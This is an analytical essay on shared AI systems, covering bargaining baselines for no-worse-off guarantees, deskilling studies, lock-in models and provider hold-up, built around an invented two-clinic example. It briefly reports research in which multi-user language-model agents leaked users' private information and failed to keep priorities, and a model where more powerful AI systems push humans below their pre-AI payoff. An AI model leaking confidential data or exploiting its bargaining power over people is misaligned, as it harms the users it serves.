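# Dependence on a Shared AI System and the Erosion of Outside Options

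## The no-worse-off guarantee and its three possible baselines

A no-worse-off guarantee is a promise to parties who rely on the same AI system that none of them will do worse with it than without it. The parties may be people, firms or states, and economists call them principals because the system acts on their behalf. The provider is the company or public body that owns the system, runs it and sets its price.

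The guarantee is easy to understand when the parties sign up, because each knows roughly what it has and can compare. It becomes harder to interpret over time, because a principal that relies on the system for years may lose the staff and skills it once used to do the same work. "Without it" then describes a worse position than the one the principal gave up. The guarantee's baseline is the level of welfare against which people judge it. For each principal, this could be what it had when it joined, what it would have today had it never joined, or what it would get by leaving now, and these can differ greatly.

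Shared AI systems already exist. Six hospital imaging networks in England chose the same supplier for an AI chest X-ray tool, which made it available to radiologists in more than 40 NHS trusts (Hughes, 2024, *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists*). Those hospitals have the same supplier but may share little else. Sharing is closer when one agent takes instructions from several people whose aims conflict. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models such an agent as choosing the action that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities, subject to two hard rules. The agent may not serve a junior user at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior one, and it may not reveal private information to people without clearance. In tests of 26 language models on simple cases of this problem, leading models often failed to keep their priorities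 stable once users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on.

The formula has weights and rules, but none of them stops the agent from leaving a junior user worse off than she would have been with no agent.

### Why the parties want a promise

A shared AI system cannot give everyone what they want when their preferences conflict. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that assists several humans with different preferences. In the paper's main analysis, the robot maximises the sum of the humans' payoffs. The sum does not depend on how the payoffs are divided, so 95 for one person and 5 for another counts the same as 50 each. Anyone who might end up with the 5 has reason to ask for protection before joining.

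*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties deciding whether to build or buy an AI system together. If they cannot agree well enough on the policy it should follow, each may prefer its own system. A couple could end up with two domestic robots in conflict, and two nations could enter an arms race that leaves both less time to make their systems safe. Critch argues that debating whose values a joint system should serve is pointless unless each party finds joint ownership attractive, because otherwise nobody will build the joint system.

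A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would help one party without hurting another. Serving player 1 while ignoring player 2 meets that definition, so efficiency alone does not make a policy attractive to both parties. Critch therefore adds that each party must also do at least as well as its "best alternative to negotiated agreement", meaning what it expects to get if the other party refuses to cooperate. Critch ranks meeting this requirement as the easiest of six problems still to solve, which seems right as long as each party's alternative does not change.

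Timing can matter even when nobody loses any skills. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Both prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green to one that cuts it in half, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 20. But once the cake arrives, one of them gets nothing. If the robot's makers had promised that neither would do worse than half a cake, they would have kept the promise as judged by expectations at signing but broken it as judged by the result. A guarantee therefore has to specify the date at which it will be judged as well as the amount.

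*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the parties may lose little if they fail to agree. Where an AI system has little effect on outsiders, it argues, each party can run its own system for its own goals and lose only the gain from cooperation. The paper makes an exception for systems that seriously harm others, where disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation. The claim that little is lost also depends on each party being able to manage alone, which may be true when it joins a shared system and false some years later.

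### Fallbacks and the Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory represents each party's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the party prefers. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derives these numbers from choices among gambles, such as a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. He does this so that the utility of a gamble equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The zero and unit of each party's scale are arbitrary, so Nash can set both parties' utilities to zero at the outcome in which they do not cooperate.

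The disagreement point, d = (d1, d2), is the pair of payoffs the parties receive if bargaining fails. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls this the "status quo" and explains it as what the players get without any agreement. In a first bargain, the status quo and the no-agreement outcome are the same. When parties who have worked together for three years bargain again, the two differ because the status quo is now their existing agreement.

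A participation constraint requires that a party get at least its baseline from taking part. Bargaining theorists usually call this individual rationality and usually set the baseline at the outside option, the best alternative a party can take by leaving. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats this version of the constraint as a core requirement for a trustworthy negotiating agent.

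Many agreements may satisfy everyone's constraint. The Nash bargaining solution picks one of them, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

The Nash bargaining solution is the only one that meets four conditions, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists as Pareto optimality, symmetry (parties in identical positions get the same), scale invariance (changing the units of someone's utility doesn't change the outcome) and independence of irrelevant alternatives (removing options the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome). Roth proved that replacing Pareto optimality with the requirement that every party gain something gives the same solution, for any number of parties.

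With money the rule becomes very simple. Suppose two parties divide a total of S and each values every extra pound equally. Party 2 gets whatever party 1 does not, so the product to maximise is (u1 − d1)(S − u1 − d2), and it is largest when

u1 = d1 + (S − d1 − d2) / 2

Each party gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the total. This is Nash's result for bargainers who can pay each other, in which both make the same money profit.

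In the running example, two invented clinics, A and B, share an AI system worth a total of 100 a year to them. When they join, each could earn 40 a year alone. Every way of dividing the 100 is Pareto optimal, including 95 and 5. The participation constraints require that each clinic get at least 40, which limits A's share to between 40 and 60. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the clinics' gains, is 50 each. Each clinic then gains 10, and the product is 100. A split of 55 and 45 would give gains of 15 and 5, with a product of 75.

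The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best-known rival to Nash's, also gives an even split, so the result does not depend on accepting Nash's conditions. It keeps the parties' gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained. Here each clinic could gain at most 20, so each again gets 50. The two solutions agree whenever two parties divide a fixed sum of money in this way.

The formula also gives parties a reason to dispute each other's fallbacks, because each extra unit of a party's fallback adds half a unit to its share. If A persuaded B that A could earn 50 alone instead of 40, the split would become 55 and 45. Critch warns of this incentive to exaggerate. Similarly, a clinic whose fallback really does shrink loses half a unit of its share for each unit of fallback it loses.

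### Three readings of "without it"

The entry baseline is fixed at what a principal had when it joined, which is 40 for each clinic. The never-joined baseline is what a principal would have today had it never joined. It changes with demand, prices and technology, but excludes any effects of the principal's own reliance on the system. The exit baseline is what a principal would get by leaving today, after any losses that dependence has caused. Someone has to recompute it each time they check the guarantee.

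All three coincide on the first day. No time has passed, so what a clinic had is also what it would have had; it has lost nothing yet, so leaving puts it back where it started. After that, changes in the wider world pull the never-joined baseline away from the entry baseline, and the effects of joining pull the exit baseline away from the never-joined one:

exit baseline = entry baseline + change that would have happened anyway + change caused by joining

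The baselines also differ in how anyone could know them. A clinic can get its entry baseline from its accounts, and it can in principle discover its exit baseline by leaving. Someone has to estimate its never-joined baseline, because the clinic did join.

Bargaining theory does not determine which of these baselines a promise should use. Nash assumed that neither bargainer could affect the other's well-being without consent, which makes it natural to treat the fallback as what each would have alone. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, drops that assumption and distinguishes the no-interaction baseline, a party's position in the absence of the other, from the disagreement point, its position if the two fail to agree. The two parties in the model are humanity and the population of AI systems. If bargaining fails, humans lose a fraction δ of their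 pre-AI payoff b, through conflict or because AI systems compete with them for land, energy and materials, so their disagreement payoff is (1 − δ)b. As the AI side's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans end up with the larger of that amount and the minimum that keeps them useful to the AI. Both amounts can be below b. When they are, the agreement is peaceful, efficient and accepted by both sides, but it leaves humans worse off than if the two had never interacted.

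The clinics' position differs because they bargain with each other, not with the software, and A's fallback can fall without either clinic harming the other. But Mohseni's distinction does not depend on where the loss comes from. A bargain protects only a party's disagreement payoff, so a clinic that loses its capacity to work alone also loses protection.

Researchers in federated learning, where organisations train one model together without pooling their raw data, have had to choose a baseline for their equations, and their choices differ. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, compare each participant's results with the accuracy it would reach by training alone. Because that accuracy and the participant's data both stay fixed, the entry and never-joined readings agree in this setting. The comparison is a running total over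 all rounds of training, and in simulations without special safeguards, between 79% and 100% of participants still had a cumulative loss relative to training alone at round 200. An arrangement may benefit its members in the long run but leave most of them worse off for a long time first.

*Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a recomputed baseline. Its intended participants are institutions such as hospitals and research laboratories. In every round, each participant compares the shared model with its own current model and rejects the shared one if it is no better. Under this rule, three existing methods kept fewer than 12% of participants on two image datasets, because poor early versions of the shared model drove participants away and their absence made the next version worse.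 The paper's own method kept between 51% and 54%.

However, a participant's current model is not quite the one it would have had alone. If the participant accepted the shared model in an earlier round, it trained its own model from the shared one, and it keeps those gains if it leaves. Membership can therefore improve its fallback. Whether exit baselines fall depends on what members keep when they leave.

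### The two clinics three years later

Suppose three years pass and the system is still worth 100 a year. Business has improved a little, so each clinic would now be earning 44 if it had never joined. B has kept its own department and would earn 44 if it left. A has closed its department, for the kind of reasons the next section describes, and would earn only 10 if it left. In the equation above, B's exit baseline is 40 + 4 + 0 = 44 and A's is 40 + 4 − 34 = 10.

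The clinics now bargain afresh over the 100. If each baseline in turn serves as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives these splits:

| Baseline | A's fallback | B's fallback | Left to share | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Never-joined | 44 | 44 | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Exit | 10 | 44 | 46 | 33 | 67 |

(A fallback can enter a bargain in other ways too, for instance as a floor that matters only when a party would otherwise fall below it.)

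Under the exit baseline, each clinic gains 23 over its fallback, so the participation constraint holds for both. Yet A's 33 is 7 less than it earned before joining and 11 less than it would earn now had it stayed out. Compared with an even split, A loses 17 to B, although the system produces no more than before.

In the column of amounts left to share, the clinics gain 12 a year by cooperating if the baseline is never having joined, and 46 if it is exit. The difference of 34 equals the earning power that A has lost. Judging the system by how badly its users would manage without it therefore leads to the odd result that the system looks more valuable every time one of them closes a department.

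If both clinics had closed their departments, instead of only one, each would have an exit baseline of 10, and the Nash split would return to 50 each. Both would be above all three baselines, and no one could tell from their shares that either had become dependent.

The entry and never-joined baselines give the same split in the table only because the clinics' prospects improved equally. If A would now be earning 44 and B 52 had they never joined, the never-joined baseline would give 46 to A and 54 to B. The entry baseline would still give 50 to each, which is less than B would have earned without joining.

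Suppose, finally, that the clinics' contract promised that neither would be "worse off than without the system". B can say that A would have 10 without the system, so an offer of 33 more than keeps the promise. The usual definition of individual rationality supports B, because it compares an offer with what a party could get by leaving. A can reply that without the system it would never have closed its department and would be earning 44 today. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a tradition in political philosophy that supports A. In that tradition, an agreement may count as fair if everyone benefits relative to an originally fair bargaining position, and A's position after three years of dependence is no longer the original one. Both clinics are using the contract's words in an ordinary sense, so the wording doesn't settle which baseline applies.

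## How skills, capacity and markets for alternatives wear away

In the running example, clinic A's exit baseline after three years is 10 instead of 44, because A has closed its department. A loss like this can start with the staff, who get less practice when software does most of the work. The clinic may then decide that keeping up their skills isn't worth the cost. If other clinics decide the same, the independent firms that sell human X-ray readings lose their customers, and A can no longer buy the readings its own staff used to do.

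In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "AI lock-in" to mean reliance on AI that leaves people less able to function without it and exposes them when a system fails. They argue that safety research has concentrated on misaligned systems and on social effects such as unemployment, and has neglected dependence. They warn that outages or geopolitical conflicts could make the damage much worse for individuals and for whole countries. They make this case with scenarios. Measuring how much ability people lose requires experiments, and so far the results are mixed.

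### What happens to individual skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It compared 795 examinations done before the software was introduced with 648 done afterwards without using it. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

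*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this and other studies of AI in diagnosis and treats the drop as a reason for further research, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes over the same months. The patients whom doctors examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. A regression that included patients' age and sex still put the odds of detection 31% lower after exposure to AI, but it could not correct for unrecorded differences. The result surprised Romańczyk, who could only speculate that overreliance on AI explained part of it, according to Fortune (2025).

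Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. Their 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six most experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the other seven, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, and three of the experienced doctors got worse while three got better.

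The Norwegian study's confidence intervals for the odds ratio between the first and last periods are 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for the others. The earlier study's figure of 0.69 is below both. This is evidence against a lasting loss of the same size, but a smaller loss could have gone undetected, and the two teams counted different growths.

Both results could be correct. Budzyń's team measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, and the Norwegian team measured it after its doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore fade once the software is gone. If so, a clinic's exit baseline would be lowest on the day it leaves and would rise as its staff got back into practice. Neither team followed the same doctors through both a loss and a recovery, so the recovery time is unknown.

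A third group, Okumura and colleagues, followed Japanese practice over three years and found that detection without AI held steady, while doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that work, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, so a steady rate could mean that the software prevented some improvement.

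Missed learning of this kind is easier to detect in experiments with beginners. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, had nearly a thousand high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot that gave teacher-written hints, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group during practice, but 17% worse on an exam taken without AI. The hints largely removed this harm. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how long the students stayed behind.

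Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI impacts skill formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the AI group did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test without AI (p = 0.010). Because assignment was random, AI probably caused the lower average score. Developers who handed the whole task to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to work that way, so their scores may partly reflect existing differences between them and the other developers. The library was new to everyone, so the experiment can't show that AI erodes skills professionals already have.

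How people use an assistant seems to matter a great deal, although most of the evidence for this has the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but then lowered unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also reviews an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with the opposite result, in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had asked the assistant to write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

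People may also find it hard to judge how well they would manage without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may simply have asked more often. But the speed of those who used AI consistently overstated how fast they could then work alone. A clinic that estimates its exit baseline from its staff's current output with AI would also overestimate it.

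These designs correspond to different baselines. The colonoscopy studies compare what doctors can do now with what they could do at the start, which is close to an entry baseline. The randomised experiments compare people who used AI with similar people who did not, which is close to a never-joined baseline. A trainee radiologist can be better than on her first day and still worse than she would have been without AI. A promise based on her entry baseline would not cover that loss.

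### When a firm pays for skill it may never use

An employer can slow such losses by having staff do some work that the software would do better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) mentions workplaces that already do this. Some require staff to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, and the oil company Shell has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. The paper also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Practice without AI lowers output today, and the paper models when a firm will accept that loss.

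The model has two periods. A worker has skill s, the AI produces output α when it works, and it fails with probability π. The firm chooses how much of the work goes through the worker, a number h between 0 and 1. While the AI works, output is

α + δh(s − α)

where δ, also between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. The paper concentrates on workers less skilled than the AI, so s − α is negative and involvement lowers output. When the AI fails, the worker does the job alone and output is s.

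The worker's skill in the next period is

s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

where γ is the speed at which unused skill erodes and φ is the speed of learning. Skill stays level when h = γ / (φπ + γ). With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values that Singh and colleagues use in an illustration, a worker must take part in 57% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time. If it fails 10% of the time the figure rises to 86%, and at 1% it is 98%. The reason is that failures give the worker her independent practice, and a reliable system provides very little of it.

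A more reliable AI also gives the firm less reason to pay for training. In the final period the firm leaves everything to the AI, because skill would have no later use. In the first period it trains a worker only up to a target, the level at which a further unit of skill would cost as much in lost output and higher wages as it would earn during future failures. If the firm expects fewer failures, the target falls. The AI's performance when it works doesn't affect the target, because the worker's skill adds nothing then. The least skilled workers get the most practice because they are the cheapest to bring up to the target. Workers who would stay above the target without practice get none, and their skill declines.

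The firm in this model keeps a fallback to cover breakdowns. For a party that bargains over a shared system, a better fallback also raises its share, even if it never leaves. The firm has nobody to bargain with, so it ignores this benefit. A clinic that made the same calculation would keep enough skill to get through an outage, which may be much less than it would need to leave the system or credibly threaten to leave.

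Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages, so workers choose between the two partly by how much skill each job will build. This competition gives firms a reason to involve people even when they don't need a fallback. They favour the more skilled workers, just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output less and their extra skill is worth more in the labour market. A more capable AI now increases involvement, but a more reliable one may increase or reduce it. In one numerical example, involvement is highest when the AI fails about half the time.

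But workers can take their skill to the other firm. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, both firms train less than a single firm with no competitor would. Even identical firms can end up behaving differently. In one example, a firm that trained its workers fully earned 7.465 per worker, while its competitor trained nobody and earned 7.732 because it could later hire from the same pool of skilled people. Clinic A might likewise close its training programme and plan to hire radiologists from B if it ever needed them, which would work only while B kept training them.

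A department also needs established procedures, as well as skilled people. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how software organisations may fit their processes, knowledge bases, tools and tests to particular AI models, which makes them dependent on the conditions under which they produce software as well as on the software itself. Similarly, a clinic that rehired all the radiologists it had let go might still lack the procedures they used to follow.

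### How a whole population gets stuck

A clinic that wants to go back to having people do the work can copy clinics that never stopped. But when nearly everyone relies on AI, few examples remain to copy, and those who try to go back do badly at first. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how this can keep a population dependent on AI even after AI has become a poor choice.

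Each person in the model either works alone and earns an amount equal to her skill s, which lies between 0 and 1, or uses AI and earns b whatever her skill. Skill changes according to

ds/dt = λ(1 − s) while she works alone

ds/dt = −λs while she relies on AI

so practice moves skill towards 1 and reliance moves it towards 0, both at speed λ. From time to time each person looks at someone else and may copy that person's way of working, with a higher probability if the other person earns more.

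Suppose first that everyone works alone and has become an expert, with s = 1. A few people try AI and earn b. Others copy them often enough for AI to spread only if b is above 1, which is what an expert earns working alone. Adopting AI costs nothing, and new adopters still have all their skill.

Now suppose everyone has used AI for so long that their skill is close to 0. Someone who stops using it earns almost nothing at first. Her skill recovers to 1 − e^(−λt) after time t, but she may return to AI at any moment, and anyone who copies her also starts from almost nothing. Independent work spreads only if each person who stops using AI is copied by more than one other before returning to it. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a person's skill, averaged over her time without AI, is greater than b.

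How much skill she regains depends on ρ, the speed at which skills change relative to how often people switch between working with and without AI. If people switch rarely, ρ is large and someone who stops using AI has time to relearn. At ρ = 0.4 and with the strength of imitation that Lambiotte uses, the population returns to independent work only if b falls below 0.32. If b is between 0.32 and 1, the population stays as it is, whether everyone is an expert or everyone uses AI.

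At b = 0.6, for example, each person in a population of AI users earns 0.6, but would be earning 1 if AI had never spread. Anyone who leaves while the others stay starts at about 0. Every user is therefore better off with AI than they would be if they left that day, so they would all count as protected under a guarantee that used the exit baseline.

A temporary price cut can bring this about. Lambiotte starts a simulated population at b = 0.6 with few AI users, raises b to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, then returns it to 0.6. In this version, a few people switch at random, so there is always someone to copy. When the cut lasted 15 time units, AI use fell back afterwards in every run. At 16 units it stayed high in 30% of runs, and at 17 units in all of them. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 16 units is roughly four months. Skills remain below their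 old level after the price goes back up, so working alone brings less benefit than it did before the cut.

In the model, doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49, so a dependent population goes back at a higher value of AI. Slowing the loss of skill does not change that threshold, but it means a price cut must last longer to trap people, from about 11 time units when skills erode fastest to about 37 when they erode slowest. Retraining therefore helps people who already depend on AI, and tools that keep users in practice give a population more time before it becomes dependent.

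Average skill is a poor guide to whether a population can return to working without AI. Lambiotte compares populations in which 70% of people use AI and mean skill is 0.6. Those in which non-users hold much of the skill return to independent work, while those in which AI users hold most of it end up relying on AI completely, because the users' skill fades before they use it. A unit of skill has about three times as much influence on the outcome when a non-user holds it. Among clinics, the few that still read their own scans would therefore matter more than their number suggests.

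Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data. Other rules of imitation gave the same general pattern but different thresholds. People in the model look only at what others earn today, so they don't foresee that a bad year of retraining would lead to an income of 1. A hospital that can borrow and plan should leave a bad arrangement sooner than they do.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, presents a closely related model with an opposing effect, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people use similar tools, because the results become alike. A population can get stuck only if the earnings people lose as their skills disappear exceed the earnings AI users lose through this crowding, by a margin that grows with random switching. In a simplified version with moderate crowding, adoption jumps when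 the benefit of AI passes 0.925 and falls back only when the benefit drops to 0.325. Making AI output more varied weakens the crowding, so it also makes widespread use harder to reverse. Crowding might give writers and designers some protection, but it would give clinics little, because correct readings of the same X-ray should agree.

A person can become dependent without copying anyone. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a learner who hands over more tasks whenever the AI does better than she does, and whose skill declines as she practises less. She ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation, depending on where she started. A more capable AI increases the range of starting points that end in no skill. It can also hide the problem for longer, because her results with AI may at first be better than they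 would have been without it.

The outcome is less extreme if she fixes the share of tasks she delegates. With a share p, her skill settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting. At Δ = 2 and p = 0.3 it settles at about 54% of the maximum, wherever it began. This suggests that a firm rule, such as a minimum number of unaided cases a month, can limit a loss that would otherwise continue, though at this rate of delegation almost half of the skill still goes. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a qualitative one, so the 54% is an illustration and shouldn't guide anyone's rota.

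### How other people's adoption shrinks the alternatives

When others adopt a shared AI system, a party that never uses it may have to pay more for the alternative or lose it. Suppose ten clinics buy X-ray readings from an independent firm of radiologists. The firm's costs are 200 a year, almost all fixed, so each clinic pays 20. If six clinics cancel to join a shared AI system, the remaining four must pay about 50 each or the firm will close, even though they have lost no skill and haven't changed how they work.

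This affects the never-joined baseline as well as the exit baseline. If one of the six had stayed out, it would be in the same position as the clinics that did, and that position has become worse. The never-joined baseline excludes the effects of a party's own reliance on the system but includes the effects of everyone else's. All six members could therefore be above it while all ten clinics were worse off than if the system had never existed.

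Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured a gap of this kind for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In experiments with real payments, college students who used the platforms wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks and $47 to deactivate Instagram if other students kept their accounts. If the other students would deactivate too, users would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to be off TikTok and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram. Students with no account would pay $67 for the others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram.

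The first pair of numbers compares keeping an account with being the only one to leave, and by that measure the platforms made their users better off. But the average user was worse off than if nobody on campus had an account, which shows that people may pay to keep a service that they wish did not exist. The students' loss presumably comes from missing out on what their friends are doing. That is different from a supplier closing, so the dollar amounts don't show how large any such effect would be for AI.

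Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, describe a way for AI to create a similar trap in the labour market. In their model a firm sees a worker's results but can't contract on effort, and it can't make him pay for a bad result. High effort always gives a good result and costs the worker cH. Low effort costs him cL and gives a good result with probability q. To make high effort worthwhile, the firm must pay at least

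(cH − cL) / (1 − q)

for a good result. The paper assumes that AI makes adequate work much easier and excellent work only slightly easier, so cL falls by more than cH. The gap between them widens, and high effort becomes more expensive for the firm to buy.

Both sides can lose, as an invented example shows. Suppose a good result is worth 22, q is one half, and the worker's outside option is 0. Before AI, high effort costs him 10 and low effort costs 4, so the firm pays 12 for high effort. He gains 2 and the firm gains 10. AI cuts the costs to 9 and 2. High effort now requires pay of 14, which would leave the firm with 8. The firm does better by accepting low effort, with an average output of 11 and a wage of 2 that only covers the worker's cost. The firm then gains 9 and the worker gains 0. Yet a worker who still had the old pay of 12 would adopt AI anyway, because he could put in low effort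 and raise his own gain from 2 to 4.

In Fahn and colleagues' model of a labour market with many such firms and workers, lower profits from good jobs lead firms to advertise fewer of them. Work becomes harder to find and workers' outside options fall, which makes low-effort jobs still more attractive to firms. A worker's alternatives can therefore get worse even if he is as good at his job as ever. The result assumes that AI eases low-effort work more than careful work. If it eased careful work more, the difference in difficulty would narrow and firms could get high effort for lower pay.

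### When AI improves the alternatives

Joining can also improve a party's outside option. Contractor and Reyes's participants did better on a test without AI after they had used it, and hospitals in federated learning keep the gains from a shared model they have already trained on. The change caused by joining is then positive in the equation that connects the baselines. A clinic whose junior staff ask the system to explain its readings might leave after three years with better radiologists than it would otherwise have had, but the closest experiment followed people for one week.

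AI can also make new suppliers possible. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes how AI agents make software easier to produce, though it warns against assuming that productivity across the economy will rise automatically. A clinic that could not afford to build its own scheduling or reporting tools may now be able to, and a small firm may be able to offer a service that once required a large one. The fixed costs that closed the radiologists' firm in the example would matter less to a new supplier that needed fewer staff.

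The most important possibility for clinic A is that it could switch to another AI system instead of going back to human work. Its exit baseline of 10 assumed that it could not. If A could earn 38 with a competing system after switching costs, its exit baseline is 38, and closing the department has lowered that baseline by 6 instead of 34. Lost skills would then matter mainly when every system was unavailable at once, as in the outages and conflicts that Kim and colleagues worry about, or when the competing systems all ran on the same underlying model. At other times, A's position would depend much more on the number of suppliers and the cost of switching between them.

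## Switching costs and hold-up by the provider

So far the two clinics have divided the system's value of 100 as if the provider charged nothing. A real provider charges a fee, and the most it can charge depends on what its users would do if they left. Clinic A weakened its position against the provider, as well as against clinic B, by closing its department.

### How a competitive choice becomes dependence on one partner

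Before a clinic signs a contract for an AI system, several suppliers may compete for its business. Afterwards it trains its staff on the system it chose, converts its records and rewrites its procedures. Economists call this relationship-specific investment, because it is worth more if the clinic stays with that supplier than if it leaves. When the contract comes up for renewal, other suppliers must offer enough to make up for what the clinic would lose by switching.

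The economist Oliver Williamson (2009) explains in *Transaction Cost Economics* that competition among many bidders at the outset can become an exchange between very few parties, both during the contract and at renewal. He called this change the "fundamental transformation". Some of the dependence is visible from the start, but some develops later as people learn by doing, so a clinic may not know when it signs how dependent it will become.

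Hold-up means using another party's sunk, relationship-specific investment to demand better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 of fixed costs and $1,500 of running costs. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to almost $3,500 and still keep the service, so $2,000 a day is at risk. Without a second publisher, the owner could only move the press, which would bring in $1,000 a day after running costs. The owner would then accept anything above $2,500, putting $3,000 a day at risk.

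The press owner can also hold up the publisher, for example by inventing breakdowns, because a newspaper loses money as soon as printing stops. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait and print elsewhere, generally did not. A hospital that needs emergency scans read within the hour is more like the newspaper than the book publisher.

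Neither threat requires a monopoly in the usual sense. Even if new firms can enter the market freely, the press will still be expensive to move. A regulator who counts AI suppliers therefore learns how much choice new customers have, but much less about the position of customers who signed three years ago.

Clinic A became dependent partly because it stopped spending on its own department. This weakened its bargaining position in the same way that investing in the provider's system does, by making leaving worse relative to staying.

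### The highest fee each clinic would pay

Suppose each clinic gets a gross value of 50 a year from the system, whether or not the other clinic uses it, and serving the clinics costs the provider nothing. The highest fee a clinic would pay is its gross value minus what it would earn by leaving.

| Clinic | Gross value | Earnings if it leaves | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either clinic at entry | 50 | 40 | 10 |
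| B after three years | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| A after three years, with no rival system | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A after three years, with a rival system | 50 | 38 | 12 |

If A had kept its department, the highest fee it would pay would also be 6. The other 34 of the current maximum of 40 is the earning power A has lost. At any fee between 6 and 40, A is better off staying than leaving but keeps less than the 44 it would be earning today if it had never joined. At fees above 10, A also keeps less than the 40 it earned before it had the system, and at a fee of 40 it keeps only 10. A rival system that A could join would lower the highest fee to 12, even if A rehired no radiologists.

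A provider that can charge each clinic a different fee could now collect up to 46 a year, compared with 20 at entry. If it must charge both the same, a fee of 6 brings in 12 and a fee of 40 brings in 40 from A alone. It would choose 40, so A's dependence on the system would price B out. B kept its department and can manage without the system, but it would produce 44 instead of the 50 it could produce with it.

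A provider will not always get the highest fee. If the provider and each clinic take equal shares of the gain from continuing, as in the Nash bargaining solution, A pays 20 and keeps 30, while B pays 3 and keeps 47. A is still 10 below its entry baseline.

Limiting one part of the price may not help much. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a foreign monopolist that sells AI to a country's firms and charges both for access and for each unit of use. In the model, capping one fee shifts the monopolist's profit to the other. If A's contract fixed only the price per scan, the provider could raise the annual subscription.

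### Investing too little, or depending too much

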